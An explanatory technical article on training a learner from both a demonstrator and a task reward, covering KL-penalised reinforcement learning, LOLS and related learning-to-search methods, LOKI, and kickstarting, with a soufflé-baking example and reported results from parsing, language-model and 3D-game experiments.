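# Learning from a demonstrator plus a task reward: when the learner ends up better than its teacher

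## The reward, the demonstrator and the penalty for leaving it

Imitation learning trains an AI system, the learner, to behave like a demonstrator, which may be a person, a recorded dataset or another model. Reinforcement learning trains a system to score well on a task reward, a number that measures how well the task went. Developers of game-playing programs, robots and language models often apply both to the same system. Imitation means the learner starts with reasonable behaviour, and training on the reward can make it better than the demonstrator. Whether it becomes better, and by how much, depends a good deal on how strongly the training holds it to the demonstrator's behaviour.

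Suppose a home cook's soufflés rise one time in five. The cook follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy covers decisions such as how much longer to beat the egg whites, given how they look, and whether to open the oven door now. The task reward, given only at the end, is 1 if the soufflé rises and 0 if it collapses. The simplest way to learn from this cook is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on recordings of the cook. The learner adjusts its policy to predict what the cook did next in each recorded situation, without using the reward.

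A perfect clone's soufflés also rise one time in five. The recordings don't show which habits made a soufflé rise and which made it collapse, so the clone copies both as often as the cook does them. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of imitation as matching the expert's performance when no task reward is available. If the cook's failures come from random slips, though, a learner that always takes the cook's most frequent action will leave out the slips and do better than the cook. More often the clone does worse, because demonstrations are expensive and few. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) says that, for this reason, cloning alone is typically insufficient in complex environments.

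Training on reward alone has a different problem, which is that the learner may almost never succeed. Suppose the recipe has twelve steps, a beginner could do ten different things at each, and only one sequence produces a soufflé. A learner that acts at random succeeds on average once in a trillion attempts, and every failure returns the same 0, with no hint about what to change. Real tasks are more forgiving, but they still present this difficulty. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher* that a language model in reinforcement learning usually receives its reward only at the final token (a word or piece of a word), which can make training inefficient. The clone of the cook, though mediocre, will probably produce a risen soufflé within its first few attempts, and training can then reinforce what worked.

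### The objective and its solution

The common way to combine the two signals begins with a reference policy, a fixed policy that is usually a clone of the demonstrator. Training then searches for the policy π that maximises

expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference. The KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the learner has moved. It is the average, over the things the learner does, of log(π/π₀), and its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree, and an action that the learner takes about 2.7 times as often as the reference adds one nat each time it occurs. The penalty weight β sets the price of departure: at β = 0.5, a nat costs half a point of reward.

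This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Let y stand for one complete attempt at the task and r(y) for its reward. Written out, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in the inner brackets does not sum to one over all attempts, so divide it by its total, Z, and call the result q:

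q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is now β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best π is q. For each attempt, q is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) cites work from 2010 for the result.

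Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior (what one believed beforehand) by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior. Here the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) measures the fit to the evidence, and q is the posterior. To make the correspondence exact, they define a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), so rewards can never exceed zero. Conditioning the reference on "yes" then gives q at β = 1. On this view, β sets how strongly the evidence changes the prior. A weak penalty treats the observation as "absolute truth", in the words of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), and a strong one makes the update modest.

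On the same reading, maximising reward without a penalty goes wrong because there is no prior, so the optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for first place. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. That may be fine for a cook, but it makes a language model's text repetitive, and they list cases where researchers observed this, from translation to code generation.

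### Why the optimum cannot earn less than the reference

The reference is itself one of the policies that the search could choose. Its KL divergence from itself is zero, so its score on the objective is just its expected reward. The optimum q must score at least as well:

expected reward under q − β KL(q ‖ π₀) ≥ expected reward under π₀

With the penalty moved to the other side of the inequality, q earns at least β × KL(q ‖ π₀) more reward than the reference. This gain is strictly positive if the reference's actions differ at all in reward. This is the basic reason to expect a learner with both a reward and a demonstrator to improve on its starting point, and it holds for every positive β.

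That result guarantees a learner truly better than its demonstrator only if three conditions hold. First, the reward must be correct, because the inequality concerns the measured reward, and a learner can keep raising that after true quality starts to fall (overoptimisation). Second, the optimisation must be exact or nearly so, because real training only approximates q, and a poor run can end below the reference. Third, the reference must be as good as the demonstrator. Suppose the cook succeeds one time in five but the clone only one time in ten. With β = 2, the optimum raises the clone's success rate from 0.10 to about 0.15, which is still below the cook's 0.20.

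The penalty also protects less well when the clone differs from the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, BUT DON'T DO ANYTHING I WOULDN'T DO*, observe that the penalty limits how much reinforcement learning can gain in exchange for keeping very bad outcomes unlikely, provided they are unlikely under the reference. Even if the learner stays very close to the clone, and the clone is close to the trusted demonstrator, the learner can do things the demonstrator never would.

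### A worked example

Suppose the earlier clone, which is exactly as good as the cook, has one more possible outcome. It fails with probability about 0.8 (reward 0) and succeeds with probability 0.2 (reward 1). Once in a million attempts, it happens to fold in the egg whites differently, which gives a taller soufflé that does not sink (reward 1.5). Putting these numbers into the formula for q gives the following optima.

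| Penalty weight β | Collapses | Rises | Rare method | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference itself | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.000003 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.000009 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | about 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.03 | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 13.6 |

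Ordinary success doubles at β = 1 and more than triples at β = 0.5, for less than half a nat. The rare method hardly moves until the penalty is very weak. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain this through the ratio of two behaviours at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

q(a)/q(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

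The rare method starts 200,000 times less likely than ordinary success and scores half a point more. It becomes more likely than ordinary success only when exp(0.5/β) exceeds 200,000, so β must be below about 0.041. The changeover is abrupt because the ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with 1/β. If the rare method also scored 1, the exponential would equal one and the method would stay 200,000 times less likely at every β. Similarly, when every correct answer to a task earns the same reward, the penalised optimum makes correct answers more common overall but keeps their probabilities relative to each other the same as in the reference.

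The formula only multiplies the reference's probabilities, so a behaviour with probability zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. *SAGE* (2026) describes the practical effect as exploration limited to what the reference already does. No positive β brings the failure rate to zero either. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, if the reference is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a penalty on the whole policy keeps the optimum short of full correctness.

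All of this concerns coverage, which is whether the reference gives a useful behaviour enough probability for the learner to find it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for an action to the reference's. In the soufflé example, with q as the best policy, that ratio is about 9 at β = 0.5 and about 990,000 at β = 0.03. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy as both necessary and sufficient for learning in one-step problems where the learner has only a fixed dataset.

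A learner that makes its own attempts faces a cruder version of the same limit. If it starts from the clone and makes ten thousand soufflés, using the rare method as often as the clone does, it has about a one per cent chance of trying that method even once. The bottom row of the table therefore mostly describes what would maximise the objective. Actual training would very likely settle on ordinary success and appear to have converged.

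### The two orders of KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The objective above uses reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the learner's actions. It heavily penalises actions that the reference almost never takes, but penalises the learner much less for dropping one of the reference's usual actions. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference's actions. It heavily penalises dropping the reference's usual actions, and penalises new behaviour only for the probability it takes away from old behaviour.

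Reverse and forward KL differ most on outputs to which the reference gives zero probability. Zhao and colleagues note that if the learner gives such outputs any probability, reverse KL becomes infinite while forward KL stays finite. So only reverse KL forces the learner to keep the probability of those outputs at zero.

Zhang and Ba show that a forward penalty splits the objective into expected reward plus β times a behaviour-cloning term. (Cloning is itself a minimisation of forward KL, from the distribution of the recorded data to the learner.) The optimum changes too, to

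β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the soufflé example at β = 0.5 this formula gives the rare method a probability of about 0.53, against nine in a million under reverse KL. Ordinary success stays at 0.20 and failure falls to 0.27. So the order of the two arguments can matter more than a large change in β. The forward optimum does nothing to help the learner discover the rare method, however, and a learner with only recorded data cannot know the reward of something that the recordings never contain.

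Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (it settles on one cluster of behaviours) and forward KL "mass-covering" (it spreads over all of them). GX-Chen and colleagues warn against applying those labels to training with a reward, where the reward, the reference and β jointly determine the optimum. They find that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, training with either KL tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

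Experiments do not settle which order is better. In a mathematics test with a small language model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL ahead, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL well ahead, but its reference was a rough construction from the learner's own current policy and was not meant to be copied closely. The choice often depends on which samples are available. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that estimating forward KL requires samples from the reference. This suits a fixed dataset, whereas reverse KL requires samples from the learner, which reinforcement learning produces anyway.

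### Where the penalty applies, and for how long

Behaviour cloning compares the learner and demonstrator in situations that the demonstrator reached. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning usually compares them in situations that the learner reached, which can be quite different. If the learner curdles the batter in a way the cook never did, the cloned policy still assigns probabilities to the next action, and the penalty still discourages the learner from departing from them.

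Rudner and colleagues cloned expert demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door, using a neural network that gave a mean action and a variance (its spread) for each situation. Away from the demonstrations the variance shrank to nearly zero, so the clone was most certain where it had no data. For policies of this kind, the KL divergence contains the squared distance between the learner's and the clone's mean actions, divided by twice the clone's variance. A standard deviation ten times smaller makes that part of the penalty a hundred times larger. The learner was therefore penalized heavily for departing from actions that were little better than guesses, and training became slow and unstable. Replacing the clone with a statistical model whose variance grows away from the data fixed the problem.

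Comparing policies on the learner's own attempts still has a clear advantage, because the learner gets guidance in the situations it will face. On-policy distillation relies on this by training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities on text that the student wrote.

Developers also choose how long to keep the learner close to the demonstrator. The lightest option is to imitate only at the start, by cloning the demonstrator and then training on reward with no penalty. The exact optimum is then the same as for reward alone, but training rarely runs that far, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats stopping at a set KL distance as an implicit penalty. A constant β keeps the target at one row of the table, with whatever failures that row contains. If β decays during training, the target moves down the table, so the demonstrator guides the early search without setting a permanent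 limit. By the end, however, little protects the learner from errors in the reward.

Updating the reference has much the same effect as fading the penalty. Solving the problem at β = 0.5, then solving it again at the same β with that solution as the new reference, gives exactly the optimum for β = 0.25 with the original reference. Zhang and Ba use a gradual version, in which the reference is a running average of the learner's past parameters.

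A selective penalty applies only in some situations, such as those where following the demonstrator raises the chance of success. With it, the learner could keep the cook's handling of the eggs and drop the habit of opening the oven door. The cook's recordings alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so the method needs some other way to do so.

### Three meanings of "better"

A claim that the learner ended up better can refer to any of three comparisons. In the first, the learner outscores the demonstrator on the task, as when its soufflés rise 65 per cent of the time and the cook's rise 20 per cent of the time. This comparison needs a score for the demonstrator under the same conditions. The clone's score can replace the demonstrator's only if the clone is as good as the demonstrator.

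Beating reward-only training is a separate result from beating the demonstrator, and it shows that imitation helped. A learner can do slightly better than reward-only training that learned nothing, yet still do worse than the demonstrator. It can also far outperform the demonstrator but do worse than reward-only training that eventually improves further. If the reward-only training starts from a clone of the demonstrator, it already includes imitation, so the comparison measures the value of keeping the penalty, not the full value of the demonstrations.

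Most papers on training methods report the remaining comparison, with a rival method. For example, Zhang and Ba raised a small model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 per cent with a standard algorithm to 53.9 per cent with their moving reference and a new way of estimating the KL. This result compares two ways of training and doesn't include a demonstrator's score. Yang and colleagues report that some of their distilled students outperform the standard distillation method and some also outperform their own teachers.

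## Improving on a poor reference policy in language parsing

Training can combine a reward with a demonstrator without penalizing the learner for departing from the demonstrator. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) present Locally Optimal Learning to Search (LOLS), an algorithm that has the demonstrator finish some of the learner's attempts and trains the learner on how those attempts turn out. They designed LOLS for tasks such as parsing, where developers can write a demonstrator but it may be poor.

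A dependency parser works out which word in a sentence depends on which. In "John saw Mary", both names depend on "saw". The parser reads from left to right and chooses among three actions at each step: take in the next word, or attach a word to another in one of two directions. The loss comes only when the tree is complete, and it is the share of words attached to the wrong parent. (A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.)

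During training, each sentence comes with its correct parse tree. The demonstrator, which Chang and colleagues call the reference policy, is a program that uses this tree to choose its actions. The learner has only the sentence and its own earlier actions, because the correct tree won't be available when the parser is in use. An optimal reference always takes the action that leads to the best tree still reachable. That action can be hard to work out after a mistake, and parser developers used a cruder reference by default until researchers found a way to compute it.

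For each training sentence, LOLS works as follows.

1. The learner starts parsing with its current policy and stops after t decisions.
2. At that point, the algorithm tries every available action in turn.
3. After each action, either the reference or the learner makes all the remaining decisions. The reference does so with probability m, and the learner does so otherwise. (The paper's letter for m is β, which already stands for the penalty weight.)
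4. The algorithm computes the loss of each finished tree. An action's cost is the loss of its tree minus the lowest loss among the alternatives, so the best action costs zero.
5. After doing this for every t, the algorithm updates the learner to prefer low-cost actions in similar situations, and moves to the next sentence.

The reference only affects the learner's estimate of how an action will turn out. The mixing probability m works quite differently from a penalty weight, because the learner gets no credit for agreeing with the reference, even at m = 1.

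### Who acts before and after the tested action

Chang and colleagues compare the possible choices of who acts before the tested action (the roll-in) and who acts after it (the roll-out).

| Acts before | Reference completes | Mixture completes | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Can end in large losses | Can end in large losses | Can end in large losses |
| Learner | Can miss better single changes | Good (this is LOLS) | Plain reinforcement learning, much harder |

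The top row, where the reference makes every decision before the one being tested, can fail even when the reference is optimal. In the paper's example, the parser first chooses between actions a and b. The reference takes a, then c, and loses nothing. After b it would take f and also lose nothing, but the alternative, e, incurs a large loss. Training compares a with b, and c with its alternative, but never e with f, because the reference never reaches the state after b. The reference also completes every attempt, so it always follows b with f, which makes b look as good as a. The learner may therefore choose b, guess between e and f, and do badly half the time, although its measured training cost is zero.

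Letting the learner complete the attempts does not fix this. If the learner cannot tell a from b with the information it has, it will take b half the time and reach a state it was not trained on. When the learner makes the early decisions during training, it reaches that state and learns that f is better.

In the other counterexample, the reference policy completes every attempt but is not optimal. A kitchen example has the same structure. A cook can bake a soufflé in a moderate oven or a hot one, and always leaves it in for the full time. Taking it out early helps slightly in the moderate oven and enormously in the hot one. The learner soon discovers early removal, because that is the last decision and leaves nothing for the cook to complete. But when the learner tests the hot oven, the cook takes over and leaves the soufflé in, and the result is slightly worse than with the moderate oven.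 So the learner keeps using the moderate oven, although it would do much better in the hot one because it now takes the soufflé out early. If the learner completes half of the attempts itself, half of the hot-oven tests go very well, and the hot oven looks better on average.

### What the guarantee covers

Write J for a policy's expected loss and T for the number of decisions. The main theorem limits a weighted sum of two regrets, a regret being how much more the learner loses than some alternative would:

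m × [ J(learner) − J(reference) ] + (1 − m) × Σₜ [ J(learner) − J(learner with its best change at step t only) ] ≤ T × δ

Each of the T terms in the sum is the improvement available from changing the learner's choices at one step and leaving the rest of its policy unchanged. The error δ measures how far the learner's choices fall short of two separately chosen best actions, one for when the reference completes the parse and one for when the learner does.

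Suppose m = 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.02. If the learner equals the reference, the possible one-step improvements can sum to at most 0.04, so changing any one decision would hardly help and the learner is close to locally optimal. If its loss is 0.10 lower than the reference's, those improvements could sum to as much as 0.14, so the learner has beaten the reference but may not be close to a local optimum. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that the learner will either match the reference and be nearly locally optimal, or be substantially better than the reference.

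This does not guarantee an improvement on a poor reference. A learner that only matches the reference can satisfy the theorem if changing any single decision doesn't help, even when changing two together would help a lot. More data also does not always shrink δ to zero, because sometimes no single action is best for both kinds of completion. Chang and colleagues construct cases in which any algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows as 2 to the power T to reach a local optimum, even if it knows every policy's exact loss. Their construction doesn't apply to losses that only count wrong labels.

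### The parsing results

Chang and colleagues trained parsers on *Wall Street Journal* sentences and tested them on a separate part of the same collection. They used three reference policies. The optimal one always took the best action. The suboptimal one, the older default, took the right action when it was obvious and any legal action otherwise. The bad one took arbitrary legal actions. They ran LOLS with m = 0.5 and report that the exact value mattered little. The scores are percentages of words attached to the correct parent.

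| Acts before / completes | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference / reference | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Reference / mixture | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Reference / learner | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Learner / reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner / mixture (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner / learner (reward only) | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| SEARN (an earlier method) | 84.0 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

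Letting the reference policy complete every attempt worked slightly better than mixing it with the learned policy when the reference was optimal, but scored 13.6 points lower when the reference was bad. LOLS, which mixes the two, lost only 1.1 points when the reference went from optimal to bad.

Chang and colleagues state that LOLS can significantly outperform its reference, but they do not give the references' own scores. No learner could beat the optimal reference. LOLS almost certainly beat the bad one, since a parser taking arbitrary actions would not attach close to 89 per cent of words correctly. Its score of 90.2 with the suboptimal reference doesn't show that it beat that reference, which consults the correct tree and so may parse very well as long as it has made no mistake.

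The comparison with reward-only training is cleaner because that training does not use the reference, so its three scores should differ only by chance. They range from 86.8 to 87.5, and LOLS scores 1.9 points above the highest of them even with the bad reference. It is odd that arbitrary completions help at all, and Chang and colleagues do not explain why. They may help because attaching a word settles its parent immediately, so even an arbitrary completion shows whether that attachment was right.

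LOLS helped less on the other two tasks. In part-of-speech tagging with an optimal reference, it scored 94.13 per cent, against 95.61 when the reference completed every attempt and 94.10 for reward only. SEARN scored 94.88, although the paper claims that LOLS outperforms SEARN on every task. In classifying computer-network intrusions with a bad reference, the average cost was 0.266 regardless of which policy completed the attempts, as long as the learner had acted first.

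Chang and colleagues also describe a version of LOLS for problems without known correct answers, such as laying out a web page when the only feedback is how users respond to the page they saw. The reference is the existing layout system, so the learner is useful only if it improves on that system. On a small share of pages, the algorithm tries one random action and completes the page as before. They prove a similar guarantee for this version but do not test it.

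### AggreVaTe and one-step improvement

When m = 1, LOLS is almost identical to AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), an algorithm from Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). The learner acts until a random moment and tries one action, then the expert (their term for the demonstrator) takes over. The learner learns to choose actions after which the expert would do well.

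Ross and Bagnell addressed a weakness of an earlier method, DAgger. DAgger trains the learner to match the expert's actions in situations the learner reaches, and treats every disagreement as equally serious. In their example of a car near a cliff, the expert steers straight ahead once the car has gone over the edge. This is easy to imitate, so DAgger may learn to drive off the cliff. AggreVaTe avoids this because it records what happens after the expert takes over, including crashes.

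If the expert is imperfect, AggreVaTe can do better than the expert. Suppose a cook sometimes opens the oven door too early. At each minute, the learner finds that keeping the door shut and then handing over to the cook works better than opening it, so it never opens the door early. Researchers call this a one-step improvement, because the learner makes each choice as if the expert will take over straight afterwards. It takes the action with the highest advantage, which is the action's expected reward compared with what the expert would get on average from the same point. The learner still can't discover the hot oven, because that helps only if it also changes what happens later. Some recent methods of distilling language models also use advantages, to decide where the student should follow its teacher.

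An expert can also be too skilled for the learner to imitate. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road, but every policy available to the learner would fall off it. AggreVaTe still trains the learner to take the short road, because the expert would arrive safely. LOLS would be less vulnerable to this problem, because the learner would complete some of the attempts itself and fall.

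### THOR and planning further ahead

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) examines how much an imperfect expert can harm a one-step learner. The learner has an estimate of the future cost from each state, for example one learned from expert demonstrations. In the paper's worst case, the learner can move to either of two rows of states at every step. A step in the top row has a cost of 0, and a step in the bottom row has a cost of 1. But the estimate puts the future cost slightly above 0.5 for the top row and slightly below 0.5 for the bottom row. A learner that looks one step ahead and then relies on the estimate always moves to the bottom row, so it incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. If each step's cost counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, its total cost is 99, compared with zero for the best policy.

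Looking two steps ahead prevents this mistake, because the calculation then includes the real cost of a step in the bottom row. Their method, THOR (Truncated HORizon Policy Search), minimises the real cost over the next k steps plus the estimated cost from there on. At k = 1 it amounts to AggreVaTe, and with unlimited k it is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the estimate is wrong by ε and γ is the discount per step (0.99 in the example), the learner's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

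ε × γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

So a worse estimate requires a longer plan. Ignoring constant factors, keeping the shortfall below 1 takes 10 planning steps when ε is 0.1 and 69 when ε is 1.

Sun and colleagues say that with LOLS it is difficult to quantify how much a learner can improve on its expert, and they present this bound as filling that gap. But their theorems compare THOR with the worst case for a one-step learner, and they don't show how much THOR improves on the expert. In simulated control tasks with continuous movements, THOR needed k to be about 20 to 30 per cent of the task's length, while the one-step version learned very little. THOR also learned faster than reward-only training on a task where a two-link arm must swing upwards and is rewarded only for success.

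### LOKI and switching from imitation to reward

In *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler combination called LOKI (Locally Optimal search after K-step Imitation), which imitates the expert for K rounds, then trains on reward alone. Because imitation improves the learner on average but not necessarily at every round, LOKI draws K at random from a range, with later rounds more likely. They proved that LOKI performs nearly as well as reinforcement learning started from the expert's own policy. The learner can therefore surpass the expert, although it may still stop at a local optimum.

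They criticize LOLS on practical and theoretical grounds. LOLS must return to the same state to try each action, which is easy for a parser but impossible for a robot that has fallen over. In theory, neither LOLS nor their own simplified version of it is guaranteed to beat the expert on average, because the two kinds of completion may have conflicting requirements. LOKI avoids this conflict by using the expert and the reward at different times.

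Cheng and colleagues tested this on five simulated control tasks, averaging over 25 runs. They made an imperfect expert by stopping a standard reinforcement learning algorithm before it had finished learning. On a two-legged walker, imitation alone reached the expert's level in about 15 rounds, while the expert had needed 100, but then stopped improving. LOKI learned as quickly at first, then beat the expert and finished at the same level as a learner that had started from the expert's policy.

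THOR and the simplified LOLS beat the expert on the two easier tasks, a pendulum and a reaching arm, but did worse than reward-only training on the one-legged hopper and the two walkers. Both methods relied on estimates of future cost learned only from the expert's runs, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in those estimates in states the expert had not visited. The original LOLS instead completes each attempt and measures its actual loss, so these results are stronger evidence against the simplified version than against the method used for parsing.

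### The 2023 version for language models

Language models made it easy again to return to a state, since a state is just the prompt and the words so far. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, led by a different Chang, adapted these methods to text. Their demonstrator, the guide, was a model fine-tuned on example texts, and the learner started from the same model. They compared several methods with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

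- AggreVaTeD, a version of AggreVaTe for neural networks, has the guide complete the learner's partial texts.
- PPO++ has the guide write some of the openings and the learner complete them. The learner also writes openings of its own, so it does get practice in states that the guide would not reach.
- D²LOLS runs AggreVaTeD for part of the training and then switches to PPO++, much as LOKI switches from imitation to reward.

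Chang and colleagues preferred switching over LOLS's mixing because, as Cheng and colleagues had argued, the two kinds of completion can conflict.

All the methods clearly improved on the fine-tuned model, but any advantage over PPO was small. On positive film reviews, the fine-tuned model scored 0.55 for sentiment, LOLS 0.93 and AggreVaTeD 0.95, while PPO, PPO++ and D²LOLS all scored 0.97. On writing sentences from a given set of words, D²LOLS scored 16.96 on one standard measure and PPO 16.91, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even PPO was not trained on reward alone in these tests, since it started from the fine-tuned model and kept both a KL penalty and an imitation term. On a summarisation task, a judge model rated PPO++'s summaries above the dataset's own 55.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 for PPO, 49.0 for AggreVaTeD and 44.3 for the fine-tuned model.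 The summarisation figures come from one training run per method and do not include D²LOLS.

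## A small teacher and a larger student in simulated 3D tasks

Researchers who train game-playing agents often have an older agent that does the task moderately well. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used such an agent to teach a new one. Kickstarting combines imitation with the task reward from the start and reduces the imitation as training goes on, whereas LOKI imitates first and then switches to the reward. Because the teacher is a neural network, it can supply its action probabilities in any situation, including ones it would never reach itself.

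### The kickstarting loss

The student acts in the simulation according to its own policy. In every situation it reaches, the teacher's network receives the same observations and computes how likely it would be to take each action. Training then minimises

reinforcement learning loss + βₖ × H(teacher, student)

where H is the cross-entropy, −Σ teacher(a) · log student(a), summed over the possible actions a. The imitation weight βₖ can change from one update k to the next. Once it reaches zero, the student trains on reward alone.

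Suppose the teacher turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.69 for a student that is equally likely to turn either way, and 0.33, the lowest possible value, for one that matches the teacher. The difference of about 0.37 nats is the first student's forward KL divergence. In any given situation, lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

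Schmitt and colleagues compare this term to an entropy bonus, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to stop a policy settling on one action too early. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With n possible actions,

KL(student ‖ uniform) = log n − entropy of the student

so a bonus for entropy pulls the student towards acting at random. Kickstarting puts the teacher in place of the uniform distribution (and swaps the order of the KL). Both terms help the student find rewarding behaviour, but neither a random policy nor a copy of the teacher is the goal.

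*Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) describes a robot whose developers made this substitution literally, replacing the entropy bonus with a fixed-weight distillation term. They kept the teacher's preferred action but gave the teacher's distribution a fixed spread, so that a student matching it would still vary its actions. The fixed spread also avoids the near-zero variance that made the penalty so harsh for Rudner and colleagues' robot hand.

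In the original policy distillation method, the teacher acted and the student trained on the situations that resulted. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared this with letting the student act, without a task reward, in 1,000 random grid worlds. Students that acted for themselves reached the teacher's performance in a third as many steps on average.

Czarnecki and colleagues also found a flaw in the kickstarting update. The imitation term changes what the student does in each situation but does not account for how that change affects which situations the student reaches next, so the update does not steadily reduce any single quantity. In simple cases without a reward, the student still converges to the teacher. However, they constructed a task with a reward in which the student's policy cycles forever, because the teacher can distinguish two situations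 that look the same to the student. Subtracting the next step's cross-entropy from the reward fixes this. In practice, researchers often hide the problem by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, and fading the imitation weight to zero removes it.

### One small teacher

Schmitt and colleagues used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D environments, including finding a way through mazes, foraging for food, playing laser tag against computer-controlled opponents and doing visual search tests from psychology. On each task, human performance is 100 and any higher score counts as 100. The overall score is the average across tasks. The cap stops an agent from making up for failures with superhuman reaction times on a few tasks.

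The teacher had 2 convolutional layers, which process the image, and the student had 15. After 10 billion frames (images from the simulation), the teacher scored 39.7. The student reached that score after about 1 billion frames and scored 56.9 after 10 billion. The same large network trained from scratch on reward alone scored 51.9.

Its lead over reward-only training was 13.3 points after half a billion frames but 5.0 at the end, and longer training might have narrowed it further. The frame counts also leave out the 10 billion frames used to train the teacher. That is fair if the teacher already exists, but not if developers have to train one first.

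### How long to keep imitating

Schmitt and colleagues set the imitation weight with population based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Each agent occasionally compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random, and copies the other's network and settings if the other is significantly better. Whether or not it copies, each setting has a fixed chance of a small random change. The weight can therefore change during training without a schedule set in advance. In the best agent, the weight was almost negligible after 2 billion frames.

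They also tried constant weights and weights that fell linearly to zero. In the table, "total imitation" is the average weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, over which it applied. This figure is not in the paper but follows from the schedules.

| Imitation weight | Total imitation | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
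| From 1 to 0 by 1 billion | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 by 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 by 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to 0 by 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 by 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Population based training | varies | 39.4 | 56.9 |

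The final score rises with a little imitation and then falls as total imitation increases. Schedules with the same total finish close together, even when their starting weights differ. Each score is an average over the best three agents in a population, and the paper gives no error ranges, so the pattern is only suggestive, though the large differences are hard to dismiss. With a constant imitation weight of 1, the student beat its teacher by 1.5 points but fell 10.7 points short of reward-only training. Two of the slower-fading schedules also finished slightly below reward-only training.

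Three of the six hand-made fade schedules beat population based training, by up to 3.9 points, and the other three did worse. Schmitt and colleagues consider population based training an efficient alternative to trying many schedules. It may have missed the best schedule because it selects agents by their current score. After 1 billion frames, all the students with a teacher scored between 39.2 and 41.3, so it was hard to tell from their scores which schedule would finish best.

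### What the larger network contributed

The student finished 17.2 points above its teacher. The large network trained without imitation finished 12.2 points above the teacher, so about 70 per cent of the gap could come from the network alone. Imitation added the other 5.0 points, and it added 8.9 with the best hand-made schedule.

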